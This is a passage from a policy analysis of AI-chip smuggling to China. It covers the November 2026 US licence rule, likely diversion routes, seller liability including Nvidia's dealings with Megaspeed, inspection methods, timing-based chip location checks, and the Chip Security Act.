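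Together, the seizures were worth about $25 million. The trade gap averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If the whole gap was smuggling, and smuggling continued at that rate, customs caught about 1.5 per cent of it in 2026. If only a quarter of the gap was smuggling, the share caught would be nearly 6 per cent. If the whole gap was smuggling and smuggling had since tripled, the share would be about 0.5 per cent.

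These rates are also rough for other reasons. The seizures and the gap come from different years. Officials have not said that the seized servers were going to China, and goods that pass through an airport may never have been part of the gap. Customs may value a server at less than the black market does, and the total may leave out seizures from the other three attempts.

Even the highest of these rates would do little to deter smugglers who lose only the goods when caught, because a 6 per cent chance of loss raises the break-even price by about 6 per cent. Malaysian customs would need to catch a much larger share of shipments, or put the people behind them in prison, to make the route unattractive.

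### The US rule of November 2026

Enforcing Malaysia's permit requirement depends on officers finding mislabelled boxes, whereas BIS's rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies at the point of sale. The seller needs a licence before shipping controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or before anyone transfers them within those countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

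Buyers are exempt from this requirement if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep installing chips in a Malaysian data centre, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence.

The second part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

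Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites share resources and run as one system. They also need a licence if they start serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived. Operators that have already done so must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Online shopping and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

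The rule differs from a prosecution in what the government has to prove. For example, prosecutors don't appear to have charged Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and investigators have spent more than a year trying to establish where its chips went. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, compared with the $4.6 billion of imports that C4ADS found. The $12 billion may include machines that Nvidia's partners have not delivered.

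The new rule lets BIS act without settling any of this first. Megaspeed needs a licence to receive more chips in Singapore or Malaysia, and another to rent large amounts of computing power to Alibaba. To get a licence, it has to persuade officials that its business is genuine, whereas in a criminal case the burden of proof would be on prosecutors.

The rule would also have affected most of the alleged smuggling. If Bloomberg's sources are right about OBON, more than nine-tenths of the roughly $3.4 billion in the table of cases went through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. In the Los Angeles case, paperwork naming Malaysia or Singapore looked valid because exports to those countries needed no licence then. A false address there no longer makes a shipment look legal. But investigators have watched these countries closely since at least 2024, so the cases probably exaggerate their share of the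 smuggling.

A licence requirement does much less against smugglers who disguise their goods, for example as "computer components", because they don't apply for a licence. Hsu and others in the Texas case allegedly falsified the nature of the goods, and the Malaysian shipments also carried false descriptions.

The timing was better than in 2025 because buyers had far less time to stock up. The Biden administration published its worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, months before companies had to comply. OBON's imports climbed steeply that April and May, and in the same weeks $510 million of servers were allegedly diverted, about a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in two years. BIS published the new rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, although many in the industry had expected at least some of the changes.

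### Where the trade could move

The licence for the five countries depends on where the chips are going, not where the buyer is headquartered. A Singapore company could therefore still order servers for delivery to an unlisted country. Companies already commonly buy through Singapore for delivery elsewhere. In early 2025 a Singaporean official said that chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to customers there.

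India is the most likely destination for such orders. It isn't on the list, C4ADS has already traced restricted chips through it, and one Indian company has sent Nvidia servers to Russia. Japan is another possibility. Vietnam looks similar but is harder to use legally, because it has long belonged to Country Group D:1, and the new rule restores BIS's earlier licence requirement for that group. C4ADS still found chips passing through Vietnam between 2023 and 2025. The earlier requirement evidently did not stop small shipments, though some may have predated it.

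The effect of BIS's power to add countries depends on how quickly BIS uses it. Traders took two to four months to build routes to Russia through its neighbours. If chip smugglers took three months to set up in a new country, and BIS added that country a year after the trade started there, they would lose three months of trade in every 15, or a fifth of the flow. If BIS acted after three months, they would lose half. BIS took three years to add Malaysia and Singapore after it extended its controls in October 2023. At that pace, smugglers would lose about 8 per cent.

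Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for American buyers. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade were all US companies whose owners lived in the United States. The Malaysian subsidiary of a similar company could pass the headquarters test on paper. Its supplier would have to report the sale, which BIS could then check, but a false report would be no harder to write than the false end-user papers in the earlier cases. Chinese-owned companies in the United States should fail the test if the supplier identifies their ultimate parent.

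Remote compute was the largest legal alternative to smuggled chips. Before the rule, according to Bloomberg, Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. To keep renting that much without a licence, Chinese companies would have to split it among about 1,300 unconnected sites, each below the threshold. This would be useless for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips working together. It might suit a company that only wants to run a finished model, since each site can handle different users' requests.

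Closing the rental route could increase smuggling. If a tenth of the rented computing power moved to smuggled chips, smugglers would have to supply another 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates they moved in 2025. In the first weeks after the rule took effect, rents and prices rose in China while rents fell in the United States, which is consistent with such a shift. Some operators have also begun to offer for sale chips they had planned to rent to Chinese customers. Smugglers would be eager to buy these chips, though reselling any that are in Malaysia or Singapore requires a licence.

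The number of smuggled chips could therefore rise while China's total computing power falls, so the rule would look like a failure if judged only by the number of smuggled chips. The outcome also depends on BIS, which will consider applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case. If it approves most of them, remote compute will continue much as before.

### The arguments over the rule

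Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials describe the data-centre control as a logical extension of earlier rules. Suppliers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world, but the same company could rent those chips without one. BIS argues that renting gives Chinese developers the same ability to train models, which could support weapons development or cyber-espionage. This is hard to dispute if the aim is to limit Chinese computing power, but it is a weaker argument if the aim is only to stop smuggling, because a chip rented in a Malaysian data centre has not been moved anywhere illegally. Malaysia investigated reports in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country for AI development, and found no evidence of illicit trade.

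Singapore's ministries responded cautiously, saying they were discussing the rule with Washington and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies trusted access, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' export controls. The government has prosecuted such companies for fraud, so it can fairly argue that a blanket requirement treats honest local firms as suspects.

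Malaysia has more at stake in manufacturing and data centres. Super Micro's plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn makes racks and motherboards there. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL is developing a 275-acre data-centre site, and Microsoft has committed $2.2 billion to a Malaysian cloud region. Under the rule, Microsoft qualifies for an exemption that YTL doesn't. This favours American firms more than the risk of diversion alone justifies, since three of the US smuggling cases involved American front companies. But US officials can inspect a large American cloud company's records and punish it at home, which they cannot easily do with YTL.

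The industry's objections are mostly about uncertainty. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre companies to challenge the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. It also says some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful can be contested. Because of those claims, a company might face penalties for deals it thought were legal. Suppliers also have to check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which raises costs for every legitimate buyer. However, suppliers that sold to Company-1 and Megaspeed might have benefited from checking more carefully. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

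On balance, the case for the rule is stronger than the case for relying on arrests, because the rule applies before the chips leave the legal supply chain and doesn't require investigators to find each scheme. The rule's main weakness is its short list of countries.

### Trade records that would reveal the effect

Customs offices usually record complete servers under the six-digit code 847150 and computer parts under 847330. Both codes also cover many other products, so changes in the trade recorded under them are more informative than the totals.

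| Monthly series | If the rule reduces smuggling | If smuggling moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese and US server exports to the five listed countries | Fall | Fall |
| Taiwanese and US server exports to India, Japan and other unlisted countries | Little change | Rise soon after the rule began |
| Servers that China and Hong Kong import from all likely hubs combined | Fall | Dip, then recover |
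| Computer parts that China and Hong Kong import from the same hubs | Little change | Rise, if smugglers relabel servers as parts |
| Price of a B300 server in Shenzhen | Stays high | Jumps, then falls back |

The first series is the least useful, though officials are the most likely to quote it. Exports to Malaysia will fall if honest buyers are waiting for licences, whether or not smugglers have stopped. They could also hold steady because American cloud companies keep buying. The third series is the best test, with other electronics as the comparison. Price is a useful second check, but a large legal supply of H200s could lower it, and a surge in demand could keep it high, with no change in smuggling.

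None of these series will give a clear answer before spring 2027. The rule gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive, so the December figures will mix old and new trade. Chinese New Year, which always disrupts shipments, falls in early February 2027, so comparisons with earlier years should combine January and February. The deadline for data centres with existing Chinese customers also falls in February. If those customers start buying smuggled chips instead, the increase would probably first appear in the March figures.

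## Enforcement aimed at sellers and at the chips themselves

Trade records show diversion only months after it happens, and a smuggler who loses one broker may soon find another. Governments can act earlier by holding the few companies that every chip passes through responsible for where the chips go, as police and city lawyers in Chicago did with gun dealers. They can also require a way to check each chip's location.

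### What US law requires of sellers

When a distributor or reseller sells a chip on and it ends up in China, US law holds the original seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker, liable only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

BIS interprets knowledge broadly. Its guidance to exporters lists red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business or equipment that wouldn't suit the declared site. A seller that notices one has to ask questions. A seller also can't protect itself by avoiding information, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the chips. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators reminded the Commerce Department that such "self-blinding" counts against a company in an enforcement case.

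BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. CNAS calculated that several known smuggling deals from 2024, one of them worth $103 million, could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million. If a server maker would earn 10 per cent on a suspicious $100 million order and risks a $200 million fine, the order loses money on average when the chance of a fine is above 5 per cent. For a seller with a 70 per cent margin, which is closer to Nvidia's, the chance would have to exceed 35 per cent. During a shortage, even a small chance should be enough to deter a seller, because it can sell the same servers to another customer.

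The law works less well further down the supply chain. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world. CNAS recommends that chip companies require distributors to check customers as strictly as the chip companies do. Large sellers can also miss suspicious customers. According to The Wire China, investigators say that Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, was a shell company that bought thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo.

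The contract manufacturers that make the chips have separate duties. In a 2024 case, TSMC made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei. BIS now requires such manufacturers to report every quarter on some of the chip designers they work for. In June 2026, The Edge Singapore described concerns that the US government had in effect nullified its due-diligence rule for manufacturers by not enforcing a separate framework that the rule depends on. A BIS official denied that there was a loophole. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Commerce Department guidance from around the same time did not require chip producers to check whether their orders reached Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The licence rule of November 2026 put more of the burden of checking on suppliers.

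### Penalties and Nvidia's checks on its customers

The US government has so far punished smugglers much more than sellers. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. They also said fines in export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they gave no amounts, and the comparison covers all kinds of goods, not just chips. Nobody seems to have reported a US fine on Nvidia or a large server maker for diverted AI chips. In the nearest case, Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

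Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, show how slowly checks on a large customer can work.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company |
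| After June 2025 | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist |

Megaspeed reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not bind Nvidia's other customers, some of which kept supplying the company. The Commerce Department's blacklisting, reported on 24 November in Bonifacic's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (2026), does bind American suppliers, but it came 17 months later.

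Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed on 3 December. He said he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024, at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he stopped because Nvidia's staff had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

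A customer that hides equipment from its supplier is an obvious warning sign, so Nvidia had good reason to stop then. It is less clear whether it should have acted sooner. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That answer closely follows the legal test, since liability depends on what the seller knew, but it doesn't establish that Nvidia asked enough questions. Huang's undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive added to the senators' doubts, though he denied giving her confidential information.

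There is little other evidence about Nvidia's checks. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in the checks. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited an allegation by Culper Research that China accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, so its estimate needs independent support.

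Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee export controls. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether these changes will lead the company to turn away more customers. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

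Seller liability also depends on whether the government is willing to pursue a very powerful company. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's work on Megaspeed stopped suddenly. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) cites insiders who said that other cases had died inside the department and that its investigators had turned to the FBI. The government's joint statement disputes some of the reporting and says that the Justice Department took over the criminal case after the June 2025 inspection.

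### Inspectors, audits and informers

BIS has a small staff for the job. CNAS put the agency's budget at $191 million in 2025, and the Trump administration asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap. In April 2026, before the new rule added five countries to the agency's work, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* described staff losses and licensing delays.

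In the early 2020s BIS had about a dozen export-control officers stationed abroad and made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, on goods of every kind. Nvidia now sells millions of AI chips a year. If 100,000 eight-chip servers went abroad each year and every BIS check covered a different server, BIS would inspect about 1 per cent of them.

Inspectors can do much better by checking a random sample of servers. If a company has secretly sent away a tenth of its servers, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of including at least one missing server, whether the company owns 500 servers or 50,000. If it has sent away only 1 per cent, inspectors need a sample of about 300. Their workload therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the number of servers.

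Inspectors who sample chips need a list to choose from and a way to recognise fakes. Export filings show how many chips a company has received, but BIS doesn't generally require buyers to keep an inventory of what they hold now. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried real labels and serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether machines work. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and check its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

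Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Companies already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056), so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. The same sample of 29 would work, and nobody would have to visit the data centre. But the register doesn't exist, and embassies would need secure storage and staff able to spot chips with swapped serial numbers.

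Private auditors could add capacity if BIS approved and supervised them, though it has no system for doing so. Insiders can also provide information. An anonymous tip led to the arrests in Singapore, and CNAS recommends paying informers a share of the resulting fines. It estimates that a similar programme for securities fraud has helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators introduced a bill to create such a programme for export controls in April 2025.

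### How to check a chip's location

A fast reply from a chip can prove that it is not far away, which asking its owner cannot do. The check has five steps.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip combines the number with its key and sends back the result. This identifies the chip and rules out an old, recorded reply.
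4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

Each thousandth of a second (millisecond) of reply time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not on Hainan, China's southernmost large island, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals travel through air 1.5 times as fast as light travels through fibre, so a smuggler with a perfect radio link could raise the limit to 750 kilometres, still far short of Hainan.

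A slow reply proves much less. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or in Kuala Lumpur on a busy connection. The operator of the landmarks must therefore decide how slow a reply to accept. Each extra millisecond of tolerance lets a smuggled chip be another 100 kilometres away without being detected. More landmarks near likely smuggling hubs would shorten the reply times of chips that are where they should be, and so allow a tighter limit.

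Avellar and Grunewald list other weaknesses. A chip's owner can delay replies to blur its position or use faster connections to make it look nearer than it otherwise would, and someone who gains control of a landmark can falsify the timings. The check also works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, and smugglers usually divert servers before then. Requiring buyers to get a valid reply from each chip by a set date would still help, because a missing reply would be a warning and dummy servers could not have replied.

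Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At December 2026 prices in Shenzhen, that yearly cost would buy only one to four B300 servers.

### What developers have tried and what they have proposed

Developers have built a basic version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100. Huang says Nvidia has "developed and deployed" software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia designed it to work first on Blackwell chips, according to reports cited by Avellar and Grunewald.

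Fleet Intelligence is optional. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data-centre operator installs the program that reports on the chips and can also remove it. The software can therefore help an honest operator show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler can choose not to install it. Nvidia does not seem to have published how many diverted chips it has found.

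Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checking methods that they think the US government or companies could introduce within about a year. The table shows the main ones, with their ratings of how hard each is to evade.

| Method | Status | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | In use, though perhaps not systematically | Low | Smugglers forge documents |
| On-site inspection | In use | High | Slow, expensive and open to staging |
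| Inspection by live video | Used in similar form at nuclear sites | Medium | AI can generate a false video |
| Closer checks on buyers' ownership | In use by some companies | Medium | Stops before the sale, and databases have gaps |
| Random return requests | Proposed | High | Needs a register of chips |
| Timing a chip's replies | Prototype and optional software | High | Doesn't cover chips in transit |

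The ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not come from tests. The high rating for inspections looks generous after the Super Micro case, and nobody has tested the timing check on a large scale against a determined smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald are more convincing in their main recommendation, which is to run cheap timing checks all the time and send inspectors when a chip fails one.

Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose a stricter version that uses 5G mobile networks. They would put a radio inside the chip's package, so that replies don't pass through the owner's computers, where delays vary and the owner could interfere. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed phone company. The chip would report which cell it was using, and the verifier would compare that with the phone company's records. After each successful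 check, the chip would get a short-lived permit to keep computing, and would stop when the permit ran out.

They tested only the timing, in computer simulations of 20,000 checks. A smuggler might keep a chip in a banned country and carry its signals by fibre to an approved cell, so they measured how long the fibre could be before the delay revealed it.

| Length of the hidden link | Replies rejected, fast 5G service | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G |
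|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 km | 1% | Not reported |
| 150 km | 27% | Not reported |
| 300 km | 100% | Almost none |
| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G does badly because a phone or chip has to wait its turn to transmit, and the wait can hide the extra delay from a long fibre link. The fast service, designed for uses such as remote surgery, cut the gap between the fastest honest reply and the acceptance limit from 39.28 to 2.60 milliseconds. By the formula above, a hidden link could still be up to about 260 kilometres long.

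Repeated checks catch shorter links. The researchers flagged any chip that failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. This caught all 20 simulated chips with a 100-kilometre link and 14 of the 20 with a 50-kilometre link, without flagging any honest ones. A rule that permanently disabled a chip after one failure would have shut down 11 of 20 honest chips. That is about what chance predicts, since a one-in-a-thousand error rate gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 1,000 checks. Permits that renew after the next successful check avoid this problem.

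These results are limited evidence of how well the system would work in practice. Each simulated cell served one chip 300 metres from the mast with nothing in the way, while a real cell might serve thousands. The researchers did not simulate the comparison with phone-company records, and they give no costs. The plan also needs a new chip design and a private network at every site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Software checks could start much sooner.

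### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make optional location checks mandatory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the commerce secretary a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on controlled chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, to show whether anyone had diverted them.

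The bill would allow inspections or statements by the companies themselves instead of timing checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would let a company prepare, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the staging alleged in the Super Micro case supports the point. If the Commerce Department chose company statements, they would add little to the end-user papers that smugglers already forge.

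The bill's prospects had improved by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Scott signalled support for several chip bills on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to add three of them, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

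### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its own software is better evidence that the basic method is feasible, because it already estimates where chips are. The association has a stronger case on reliability, because nobody has shown how often such checks would wrongly flag honest owners as smugglers.

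Privacy is another concern, because foreign companies may not want a US supplier to know when and where their chips are running. A timing check reveals a chip's rough distance from a landmark and that the chip is switched on, but not what it is computing. On-site inspections are more intrusive. If an independent operator ran the landmarks, Nvidia would not hold the records, which would address part of the concern.

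The security objection is more serious for systems that can switch chips off. A hacker or a government that gained control of one could shut down computers at a hospital or a bank. Software that only reports a location carries much less risk, although any new connection to a chip creates another possible point of attack. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the connection between the location software and the rest of the chip. Lawmakers could start by requiring only location reporting, without remote shutdown, and investigators would still get most of the benefit.

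Some opponents fear that the rules will help competitors. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for leaving such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the US chip industry. In July, Chow (2026) reported the Chinese government's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia has little to fear in the short run, because customers are waiting for its chips and Chinese makers produce far fewer. If Chinese chips become plentiful and nearly as good, buyers who dislike US monitoring will be able to buy those instead.

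The bill's largest gap is existing chips. It would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after the requirement starts, so it would not affect the several hundred thousand already smuggled into China. Manufacturers could add timing checks to some older models with a software update, but buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to install it. The gap should shrink as those chips become outdated. Until then, chips without the check would be worth more to smugglers, and a year's notice would give them time to stock up.
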